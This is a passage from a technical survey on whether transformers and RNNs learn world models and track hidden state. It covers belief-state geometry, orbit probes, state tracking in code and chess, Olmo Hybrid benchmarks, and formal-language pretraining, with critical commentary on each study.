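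| Samples often return to the same state | Ten walkers move in ten separate corridors | There are about a million arrangements (4^10), so two random records rarely end in the same one |

Automata learning does not need the first assumption if a teacher answers questions about any string, but algorithms such as L* still need the others.

If the floor is slippery or some moves go unrecorded, the recorded moves no longer determine the room. A network that receives only this record can at best track how likely each room is.

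### Same futures instead of same continuations

In a random world, knowing which continuations are allowed can reveal little about which are likely. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other lands tails 90% of the time. Any sequence of heads and tails can follow any other, so the smallest DFA for this world has a single state. A network that always gives heads and tails equal probability would recover that DFA perfectly, although after ten heads in a row it should assign a high probability to another.

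In a random world, two pasts are equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. In the coin example, heads-tails and tails-heads are equivalent, but heads-heads is not equivalent to either. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the Myhill-Nerode relation. Researchers in computational mechanics, which studies the limits of prediction, call the groups of equivalent pasts *causal states*.

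### Updating a belief

A *hidden Markov model* is a process that moves at random among a finite set of states and emits tokens as it goes. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The observer's *belief state* lists the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far.

Suppose a lamp in another room is either on or off, with equal probability at the start. A faulty sensor reports "bright" or "dark" and is right 80% of the time. After each report, there is a 10% chance that the lamp switches. If the first report is "bright", the observer updates the belief as follows:

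1. Multiply the probability of each state by the probability of the report in that state. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for on and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for off.
2. Divide both by their total, 0.5. The probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. This is Bayes' rule.
3. Allow for a switch. The lamp is now on with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the whole update as

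η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, x is the new token, and **1** is a column of ones; multiplying a row by it adds up the row's entries. Entry (i, j) of the matrix T^(x) is the probability, starting from state i, of emitting x and moving to state j.

A process with finitely many states can need infinitely many belief states. If the sensor keeps reporting "bright", the probability that the lamp is on rises from 0.5 to 0.74, 0.835, 0.862 and so on, approaching about 0.872 without reaching it. Each value gives a slightly different probability for the next report, so no two of these pasts are equivalent, and no finite table of beliefs can be exact even for this two-state lamp. The differences shrink quickly, so a machine with a modest number of states could approximate the beliefs well, but the tester has to choose how finely to divide them.

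In a DFA with a known starting state, the observer is always certain of the state, so the belief state is just the state itself. Shai, Marzen and colleagues make the same point about Othello and chess, where the board position serves as the belief state.

### Belief states inside transformers

The theory predicts what a network should represent if it predicts a random process as well as possible. Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. The possible beliefs for this process form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

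They trained a transformer on the tokens alone and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its 64-dimensional activations. In one two-dimensional slice, the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from just any data.

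The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks, because this process's next-token probabilities have much the same geometry as the beliefs. A network that represented only those probabilities could produce a similar fractal.

A second process distinguishes between the two explanations. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit but not for later ones, like rooms 2 and 3 of the corridor. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them (R² = 0.95), while differences in next-bit probabilities explained only 31%. The network therefore kept information that does not help predict the next bit but helps predict later ones.

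The researchers had to combine the activations from all layers to find this information, because no single layer contained the whole pattern. The last layer needs only enough information to predict the next token, so probing it alone would have suggested that the network had no accurate belief.

The regression is only a probe, and Shai, Marzen and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. They note that Rick Goldstein hand-built a transformer that solves the second process perfectly without arranging the beliefs linearly, so a failed linear probe would not prove that a network lacks belief states. The processes had only three to five hidden states, and a full belief for a board game or ordinary language would need more dimensions than the network has.

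*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) uses this geometry to interpret attention as moving information around the space of beliefs. It also notes that the geometry occurs in RNNs.

### Tracking the parts separately

One way to fit a large belief into a network is to divide it into smaller beliefs. For two walkers in separate corridors of four rooms, a full belief has 16 probabilities, one for each pair of rooms. If the walkers are independent, eight probabilities are enough, four for each walker. With ten independent walkers, 40 probabilities replace about a million.

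Keeping a separate belief about each part of a world can lose information when the evidence links the parts. Suppose each of two walkers is equally likely to be in room 1 or room 2, and we then learn that they are in rooms with the same number. The separate beliefs don't change, because each walker is still equally likely to be in either room, but two of the four combinations have been ruled out.

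In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers learn one joint belief about several hidden processes or a separate belief about each. Their data came from five hidden processes running at once, with a single token for each combination of the five outputs. The network received 432 different tokens with no sign that they had parts. A joint belief would vary in 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. Networks large enough to hold the joint belief gave similar results.

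The researchers then linked the processes so that separate beliefs would make the predictions worse. The networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions gradually as training continued. Transformers therefore seem biased toward dividing a world into parts, even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. The evidence comes from small networks and artificial processes. Most of the sequences were eight tokens long, but sequences of up to 101 tokens gave similar results.

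### When some actions are hidden

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) begins with a world in which every action is visible. The researchers turn the cup-swapping task into Python sessions, in which commands rearrange the values of variables and an occasional `print` shows part of the result. A network that learns to predict the next token must track the variables to predict each `print`'s output. The researchers avoid printing the whole state, because the network could then ignore all the commands before that printout.

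They further trained Qwen3-0.6B, a transformer, on sessions with five variables and 64 commands. When each command was a single swap, the model's accuracy fell quickly as the `print` commands became rarer, from one after every command to one after every four. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model did not learn the task.

They also trained networks with 280 million parameters from scratch on sessions of up to 64 commands. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task in all five runs and stayed accurate on longer sessions, but the transformer and DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues did not. In the successful network, one head consistently used a write strength of 2, the value that reverses a stored entry. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers limited that head to a strength of 1, but the same limit on any other head made no difference.

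An observer often can't see everything a real program does. Siems and colleagues give the example of a line that swaps `a` and `b` only if a random number is below 0.5. After that line, both orders are equally likely to the observer. If the program then prints `a` and the value is the original one, the observer knows that no swap happened.

This update includes a division, the second step in the lamp example. A linear RNN cannot divide its hidden state by a total that depends on that state. It can leave the probabilities undivided and correct them when it produces an output, but the stored numbers may become too small to correct.

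For example, take a system that is equally likely to be in state 2 or state 3. A hidden action moves it to state 1 half the time, and then a report shows that it is not in state 1. The correct belief is again one half for each of states 2 and 3, however often this happens. The linear network's numbers halve every time:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
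| After one round | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After two rounds | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After ten rounds | 0 | 1/2048 | 1/2048 |

Both numbers round to zero after about 24 rounds in the standard half-precision format, or about 150 in single precision, and the network then loses the belief. A nonlinear RNN can avoid the problem by dividing at every step.

A linear network could instead store a table of the probabilities that each variable holds each value. Five variables then need 25 numbers, compared with 120 for all possible arrangements. When a `print` shows that a variable holds a particular value, the network can write a 1 into the table, which restores the lost probability. This works if the program prints every variable from time to time. But if the program repeatedly runs a step that may swap the second and third variables, and then prints only the second, the entry for the third keeps halving,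 even though anyone could work out its value by elimination.

Siems and colleagues conclude that linear RNNs can be worse than nonlinear ones at tracking states under uncertainty. They base this on these worked examples, not on an experiment that compares trained networks. The examples cover two natural ways to store a belief and do not rule out others. A linear network could in principle round each belief to one of a finite set and track it as a DFA state, but the researchers estimate that this would take 10^81 states for ten variables and ten levels of probability. Linear RNNs are still sufficient when every action is visible or the program often reveals the whole state.

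### Testing how a network extrapolates

Planets raise a different difficulty because their positions vary continuously, so two orbits almost never pass through exactly the same state, and because they have no illegal moves. The inductive-bias probe of Vafa, Chang and colleagues, which the corridor and Othello experiments used with random labels, can be used in this kind of world.

As before, the network trains briefly on small new tasks whose answers depend only on the states the tester proposes. For orbits, the answers are numbers instead of random labels, so the tester checks whether the network makes similar predictions for inputs with similar states. The tester compares the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true states.

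Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They created 100 tasks from this state, each with 100 examples. On these tasks, the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

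They also trained the network further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, a program searched for a formula that described the network's force predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m1m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one with the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m1)). When the researchers gave the oracle the true states, the same search found Newton's law every time.

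The larger force test has a weakness. The force depends on the planet's mass, but the network could not have worked out a light planet's mass from the positions, because that mass hardly affects the orbit. However, the researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be worked out from their motions. The search again found a wrong formula, in which the force fell exponentially with distance. The predictions for our own solar system also avoid the problem, because the researchers removed the planet's mass by rescaling the forces along each orbit.

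### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure comes from how the network received the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones, so the network has to learn from examples which bins are close together.

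It learned this only roughly. When Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the released network, a linear function of the token representations explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Distant bins were mostly in the right order, but nearby ones were jumbled, so a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, a network cannot compute a force that depends on them. In smaller experiments, reducing the number of bins helped much more than enlarging the representations.

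The bins are also so wide that three consecutive weekly positions contain very little usable information about the force. For a planet at Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, gravity shifts the third position by about 0.0145 astronomical units from where it would be if the planet had continued in a straight line at constant speed from the first two. Each bin is 0.0143 units wide. For planets farther out, the shift is smaller and the positions contain even less information.

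Liu, Sanborn and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, because small errors otherwise build up when a network predicts from its own predictions. With these two changes, the network learned to fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century.

The third change was to let the network use only the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

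r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the position and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions are enough for the next prediction, but they are not enough for fitting an ellipse by eye, as it were, from a long stretch of the curve. With a short window, the network developed internal representations of the gravitational force.

This reply explains much of the original failure, but it does not show that the original network had an undetected representation of gravity. The new task was also easier because each simulation had one planet and every sun had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. The original network also had to infer the mass of each sun.

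The two solutions raise the question of which is the right world model. With one planet and a sun of known mass, the planet's whole future is determined by its ellipse, its position on it and its direction of travel, or equally by its position and velocity. If two situations count as the same state when they have the same future, Kepler's and Newton's descriptions have the same states. But their predictions differ on new problems, such as when a second planet pulls on the first.

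The orbit version of the probe favors Newton's description of orbits over one based on ellipses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues note that the probe depends only on which inputs share a state, and this is true of the version with random labels. In the orbit version, however, the new tasks are linear functions of Newton's quantities, so a network organized around ellipses would have to learn a complicated conversion from 100 examples and could score badly despite having all the information. The probe therefore tests for a particular description of the world, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the tester must propose this description in advance.

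### Splitting a world into interacting machines

*From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a large world into small ones. It describes worlds as *transducers*, machines with a hidden memory that receive inputs and produce random outputs. A transducer is specified by the probability of each output y and next memory r′, given each input x and current memory r.

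A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 positions. One transducer can track its column and another its row, with 100 states each, and a third can take their outputs as inputs and compute a reward. The aim is to find such a division when none is given.

Boyd and colleagues check whether some variables can form a separate machine by measuring how much the past helps to predict the machine's future once its current memory and future inputs are known. If the amount is exactly zero, the memory contains everything relevant, and the variables can be split off. The algorithm removes the smallest such group and repeats the search on the rest.

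They illustrate this with an imaginary Mars rover. Camera images depend on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so navigation becomes one machine. The weather does not depend on the rover, so it becomes a separate machine. Battery and temperature have to share a machine, because the heater needs power and the battery's efficiency depends on temperature. During the day, a planner concerned only with reaching a destination could ignore every machine except navigation.

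When the hidden memory is unknown, the method checks the order of cause and effect. If past outputs help to predict future inputs, even after accounting for past inputs, the outputs cannot simply be the result of those inputs. For example, if a walker on a slippery floor looks around before choosing each move, the rooms visited so far (the outputs) help to predict the next moves (the inputs).

The method excludes such feedback loops, a serious restriction because most agents respond to what they observe. One of the paper's own examples contains such a loop, since the rover's heating decisions depend on earlier battery readings. The method also assumes that the rules stay the same over time and that the tester knows the joint probabilities of long histories, which are hard to estimate from data. Boyd and colleagues have not tested it on trained networks or real environments.

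### Finding states in robot video

Boyd and colleagues start with named variables, such as temperature and voltage, but a robot's camera provides only images. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ENAP to extract an automaton from recordings of robots carrying out tasks.

The method first has to create an alphabet. A network turns each image and the robot's pose into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups similar lists. Each group becomes a symbol. An RNN then summarizes the symbols and actions so far, and a modified L* treats sufficiently similar summaries as the same state.

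L* normally relies on a teacher, but here the program has only recordings. It replaces membership queries by looking up what happened after similar histories, and equivalence queries by checking whether the automaton has a path that matches each test recording. Each transition stores an average action, and a small network adds the corrections needed for precise movement.

On a Lego-stacking task, the automaton had a loop at the alignment stage that let the robot retry after a failed attempt. The table compares ENAP's success rates on real robots with those of π0.5, a general robot model that the researchers further trained on the tasks. ENAP used 23 million parameters, while π0.5 used about 3.4 billion.

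| Task | π0.5 | ENAP |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking Lego | 58.8% | 88.2% |
| Sorting objects by colour | 76.5% | 94.1% |
| Putting a hanger on a rack | 64.7% | 94.1% |

All six percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 17, so there were probably few trials, and the sorting result may depend on just three attempts. In simulation, the method outperformed a simpler imitation method by 76.0% to 73.6% at stacking cubes and by 63.2% to 53.1% at inserting a peg.

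The automaton depends on choices that a DFA test takes as given. The similarity threshold affects its number of states, and Pan and colleagues found that intermediate values performed best. The recordings cover only some combinations of state and symbol, so the automaton has no information about the others. In a video of the corridor, the same method might split room 2 into a morning state and an evening state because the light differs.

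Different image networks also produced different automata for the same peg task. Pan and colleagues judge an automaton by how well the robot performs with it, which is reasonable for controlling a robot. The states are stages of the task as the demonstrators carried it out, such as reaching and grasping. A high success rate shows that these stages are useful, but there is no true automaton to check them against.

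## What carries over to code, games and natural language

Research on whether language models can track shuffled cups matters outside the laboratory if ordinary tasks contain the same problems. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal argue that several do, because programs, chess games and stories can all describe a series of swaps among five objects.

### Cups in chess and in stories

In one story, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, all of them dimes except Carl's. They then trade in pairs, as in "Alice and Carl trade coins." Anyone who can work out who has the odd coin after any list of trades can also track a ball hidden under one of five cups as the cups are swapped.

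The chess version has a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. The notation gives only the starting and ending square of each move. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8 and a6a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. The moves are the same whichever of the two squares holds the rook, so they do not reveal where it is.

Every swap has a fixed sequence of moves like this one, so a simple program can translate any list of swaps into a chess game in which the rook's final square gives the position of the ball. This translation, called a *reduction*, proves that a network that could follow every chess game in this notation could also follow the cups. Transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot follow the cups through lists of swaps of every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

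Notation affects how hard it is to track state. Standard chess notation names the piece that moves, which may make the board easier to track. Similarly, a reader can tell from "Alice gives Carl the penny" where the penny is, so only the latest sentence about the penny matters, just as only the last button pressed matters on the easier switch. An earlier benchmark by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster also tests the tracking of objects in text. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal note that it is not among the hardest problems, although the coin story is.

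### What a reduction leaves open

A reduction shows that some inputs are hard, but it is little evidence that typical ones are. A transformer could follow every chess game that people have ever played and still fail on the games in the proof. In those games the players repeatedly swap the positions of their queens, which rarely happens in real play. The proof also leaves out the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw.

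The limit also concerns inputs of unlimited length. Up to any fixed length, a table could in principle hold all the answers, though it would need 10^20 entries for sequences of 20 swaps. A deeper network can instead compute the answers with a tree. The theory therefore predicts failure only on inputs that are long for the network's depth and contain the hard kind of update. Researchers have to measure how often such inputs occur.

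### Sensitivity in real programs

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* offers some evidence about code, using programs from CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions with inputs and expected outputs. The researchers followed the path each program takes on its given input, unrolled the loops, and counted the steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. They call this count the program's sensitivity.

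On the same measure, the two easier levels of StateBench have a median sensitivity of 0.08, compared with 0.76 for the solvable level and 0.75 for the general level. The CRUXEval programs peak at very low and very high sensitivity, with a smoother spread between the peaks. The researchers conclude that periodic state tracking, the kind needed for counting in cycles and for swaps, is important for code. They leave open where else it occurs in natural data and how much it contributes to the differences between architectures in practice.

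High sensitivity is weak evidence that a particular program is periodic. For example, a function might remove the spaces from a string, convert it to lower case and add an exclamation mark. Changing the string after any step can change the output, but nothing in the function cycles. The theorem connecting sensitivity with periodicity is about how sensitivity grows with input length, so it cannot be used to classify one short program. Even in StateBench, some aperiodic problems have a sensitivity of 0.91.

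The paper's introduction goes further and claims that many tasks involving real code require more state tracking than current language models can manage. The comparison does not establish this because it measures the programs, not how well any model predicts their outputs. A more direct test would compare a model's accuracy on programs of equal length with and without swaps or cyclic counters.

### State-tracking layers in a large language model

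Another approach is to give a language model layers that can track state and see whether it improves. Merrill, Li and colleagues did this with Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. They started from the design of Olmo 3 7B, a transformer in which three-quarters of the layers can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues, and kept the training as similar to Olmo 3's as they could.

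Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3 at predicting ordinary web text after training on 35% fewer tokens, and matched its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after training on 49% fewer. The table shows average scores after pretraining and after *mid-training*, a shorter stage on more selective data.

| Type of test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Olmo Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Olmo Hybrid, mid-trained |
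|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid also scored higher than Olmo 3 on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long input. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. A different way of extending the hybrid to long inputs raised its score to 85.0.

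The two models are harder to compare after mid-training than after pretraining, because the hybrid's mid-training partly followed the recipe for a larger Olmo 3 model. After later training on long written reasoning, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (80.5 against 74.9) but lower on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (55.2 against 57.6). The researchers suspect that the training data suited Olmo 3 better. They also found that the hybrid was unusually sensitive to small numerical differences, which may build up over its recurrent updates.

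### Whether state tracking explains the gain

The pattern of gains suggests that state tracking was not the main cause. Code is the most obvious case where a model must track changing variables, yet the hybrid was worse at code after pretraining and only slightly better after mid-training. Its most consistent gains were on multiple-choice questions, which mostly test knowledge.

Merrill, Li and colleagues have a theory that could account for this. They assume that predicting text consists of many separate small tasks, some of which an architecture cannot represent exactly. The network has to approximate those tasks with something like large lookup tables, which use up parameters and training examples. A more expressive architecture represents more of the tasks compactly and has more capacity left for everything else, including facts. They prove that, under these assumptions, greater expressive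 power always lowers prediction error. But the proof also assumes that unrepresentable tasks are spread through ordinary text, which is the point in question.

They also trained smaller models on identical data and fitted a standard formula for the prediction error:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. With α and β fixed at the same values for both architectures, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, so the hybrid learned more from the same amount of data. The formula predicts that a hybrid needs about 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The 1.9 estimate is a large extrapolation because the biggest model in the fit had about 1 billion parameters.

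The most informative experiment removed the negative eigenvalues. This reduced the hybrid's accuracy after 128 updates from nearly perfect to 36% on a test of swapped variables in code, but barely changed its general performance. The table shows how well models predicted the answers to benchmark questions, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Model | 760 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
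|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

The ability to follow swaps robustly therefore does not explain the gain. Easier kinds of state tracking might still explain it, because Gated DeltaNet can solve every aperiodic problem without negative eigenvalues, including the two-button switch that is hard for transformers. The researchers also mention more stable training as a possible cause. Nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations.

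### Tracking state and looking things up

Recurrent layers save memory on long texts but cannot hold every detail of them. A Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 megabyte however long the input is, whereas a full attention layer would store about 512 megabytes for 32,000 tokens.

Merrill, Li and colleagues tested this with short programs. In the recall task, a program lists m bits and then looks up one of them, as in `bits[36]`. In the combined task, five variables hold positions in the list, and the program repeatedly swaps their values. The network must then look up the bit at the position that one of the variables finally holds.

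| Task | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track swapped variables | Gets worse quickly as swaps increase | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Look up one bit | Nearly perfect | 83% with 64 bits, 68% with 128 | Perfect |
| Track, then look up | Gets worse | Gets worse | Essentially perfect |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the recall task. A hybrid can provably solve the combined task at every length, with the two kinds of layer in either order. A recurrent network alone cannot, because the list outgrows its memory, and a transformer alone cannot unless TC0 equals NC1. A good world model for code needs both abilities, since a program's state includes a lot of data that rarely changes and a few variables that change often.

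### Writing out a chessboard

Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4o could work out a chess position from the moves played. They gave it the first 5 to 50 moves of each of 10,000 real games and asked it to write out the board in a standard text format.

Counting correct squares can be misleading. If a board lacks only one king, more than 98% of its squares are right, but the position makes no sense in chess. Harang and colleagues therefore sampled sequences of four random legal moves from the model's board and checked whether they were also legal on the correct board, then did the same in reverse. Like the compression and distinction tests, this method compares continuations, but it needs only the model's written answer, not its probabilities.

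The average agreement fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to about 0.015 for the longest. If each move had the same chance of being legal on both boards, these figures would correspond to about 88% and 35% per move. Even so, the reported probability of a legal next move stayed close to one. As in the Othello and Manhattan experiments, checking the next move made the model look much better than checking longer sequences did.

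Harang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may track a position and still make mistakes when writing it down, so a wrong written board does not prove that the model had no accurate representation. They also acknowledge that the wording of the prompt can change the result. In addition, GPT-4o is several generations old.

### Language models as simulators

A world model should also be able to predict the results of actions. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Word to World* (2025) using text environments, where an agent types actions such as opening a drawer and the environment describes what happens. The language model took the environment's place and had to predict the next response word for word from the earlier actions and responses, including whether the task was complete.

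They compared prompted models with small models they trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. They also had seven AI agents act inside the simulated worlds, then repeated the same actions in the real environments. In the last column, 1 means that plans made in the simulation succeeded as often in the real environment as plans made there directly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, after training | Success of simulated plans, relative to real play |
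|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The TextWorld accuracy is an underestimate because a correct description in different words counts as wrong. In WebShop, the main difficulty was inventing realistic search results. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the relative success of GPT-4o's plans rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The lower score was due more to missing facts about the shop's products than to misunderstanding the effects of actions.

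These are good results for practical simulation, but they do not establish recovery. The last column compares success rates, so a simulator can describe a room wrongly without losing points if the mistake does not affect the plan. The experiment also did not check whether two histories that lead to the same state produce the same predictions. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator began with a full description of the environment, including things the agent could not see.

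The range of behaviour in the training data mattered here, as it did in Manhattan. The recordings came from GPT-4o, and the simulations were less reliable for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that often tried different actions. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, the relative success of GPT-4o-mini's plans was 0.49 when all the recordings came from GPT-4o, and 0.81 when the same number of recordings came from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini.

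### When an agent loses track

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) compares an agent's notes with the true state after every action in three artificial text worlds. The agent updated its notes after each observation and used them to choose its next action. In one world, it moved objects between rooms and containers. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent always succeeded when it had five things to track and always failed when it had 20 or more. A finer search showed that success dropped sharply at about 14 things, compared with about 19 for GPT-4o-mini and 10 for Llama 3 70B.

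Near the point of collapse, the agent's notes failed first in 71% to 78% of the failed runs that the researchers could classify, typically two steps before the first invalid action. The action failed first in at most 3%. This suggests that checking an agent's notes could give a short warning. But the order is partly built into the design, since an agent that acts on its notes will tend to act wrongly after they become wrong.

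Song and Cai take a sudden drop in success as evidence of a limit on how much state the agent can maintain, arguing that accumulating errors would cause a gradual decline. But in long tasks, a small decrease in per-step reliability can also cause a sudden drop in success. An agent that handles each step correctly 99% of the time completes 40 steps without error about 67% of the time. That falls to 13% at 95% per step and 1.5% at 90%. Song and Cai also chose the world for their main experiment partly because success had fallen sharply there in a pilot test.

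### The same automaton in different words

In the chess and coin examples, changing the notation can change the mathematical problem, because naming a piece or a coin gives away part of the state. StateBench tests a different effect. It presents exactly the same sequence of updates in six forms, so the automaton stays the same while the words change. Copying one variable into another can appear as:

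- `TMP <- b` in code;
- "Copy the current contents of cell B1 into scratch cell" in a spreadsheet;
- "Taylor moves to Bob's current location" in a story about people in rooms.

The other forms involve painted cubes, coloured lights, and numbers hidden in unrelated text. The last of these formats is borrowed from RULER. On the easiest level, small pretrained models were nearly perfect with the RULER format but close to chance with the spreadsheet. Models with 7 billion parameters also performed better on long inputs in the RULER format.

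At that level, any line about a variable gives the answer, so a model that fails must have trouble finding the right line, understanding the instruction or giving its answer in the expected form. The task doesn't require combining updates, so it would be a mistake to attribute the failure to a missing world model.

Testers can distinguish trouble with a format from trouble tracking state by first trying short sequences in each format. If a model cannot carry out a single spreadsheet instruction, a long spreadsheet problem gives little information about its ability to track state. If it handles each instruction alone but fails after 50, tracking is a more likely cause. Consistency across formats is still worth testing, because a model that understands swaps should not need a particular wording.

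### Natural language and the Chomsky hierarchy

Natural language lies slightly above the context-free level of the hierarchy. In 1985, the linguist Stuart Shieber proved that Swiss German is not context-free. A Swiss German clause can list several nouns and then their verbs in the same order. Each verb determines the grammatical case of its noun, so the first verb must match the first noun, the second verb the second noun, and so on. A stack returns the most recent item first, so it would pair the first verb with the last noun. Natural languages seem to fit a class that linguists call *mildly context-sensitive*.

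Both this result and Chomsky's argument against finite-state grammars of English assume that sentences can become arbitrarily complex. But people rarely nest clauses more than two or three deep, and many readers already struggle with "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped." A finite automaton is enough if nesting has a fixed limit, just as the corridor of four rooms can handle brackets nested up to three deep.

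The automaton can still be very large. With k types of bracket and a maximum depth of D, it needs one state for each possible list of open brackets, plus a reject state:

1 + k + k² + … + k^D + 1

For four types and a depth of three, this gives 86 states, the size of the largest automaton that Bhattamishra and colleagues extracted from their small transformers. A thousand types at the same depth would require about a billion states. A finite-state description of language is therefore possible in principle, but a stack expresses the same rules much more compactly and applies them in the same way at every depth.

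### Training on formal languages first

If formal languages share useful structure with natural ones, training on them first should help a network learn natural language. *Pretraining with Artificial Language* (2022) found some support for this. Networks first trained on languages with nested dependencies later analysed English sentence structure better than networks first trained on languages with flat dependencies. Networks first trained on languages without such structure did no better than networks that started from random weights.

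In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) briefly trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on a formal language before training it on natural language. With this first stage, the model needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same prediction error on natural language. They argue that a good formal language should have the kinds of dependency found in natural language and be within the architecture's computational limits. Their best results came from a language in which every bracket must close but brackets of different types can cross, as in `([)]`.

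Later results on training first on a formal language are less encouraging. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) reviews a replication in which the benefit did not hold consistently across model sizes, tokenizers and languages. It also cites tests in which this approach was no better than using the same amount of computation to train on natural language.

Their own experiments compared different kinds of first-stage training in models with 127 million parameters. Between the stages, they reset everything tied to particular words. After 10 million words of English in the second stage, first-stage training on other English text reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 45%. Training on Turkish reduced it by up to 37%, and training on the crossing brackets by 11%. By 300 million words, the brackets gave a larger advantage than English did.

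Most of the early advantage from natural language came from an *induction circuit*, a group of attention heads that completes repeated patterns. If "a b c" has occurred before, the circuit predicts "c" after the next "b". Fittschen and colleagues built this circuit by hand in an otherwise random network. After training on 30 million words of English, that network did as well as one that had trained on natural language first. The bracket-trained network didn't have this circuit, so its smaller but longer-lasting advantage must come from something else, which the researchers have not identified. It could involve keeping track of open brackets, but better predictions of English are not enough to show that.
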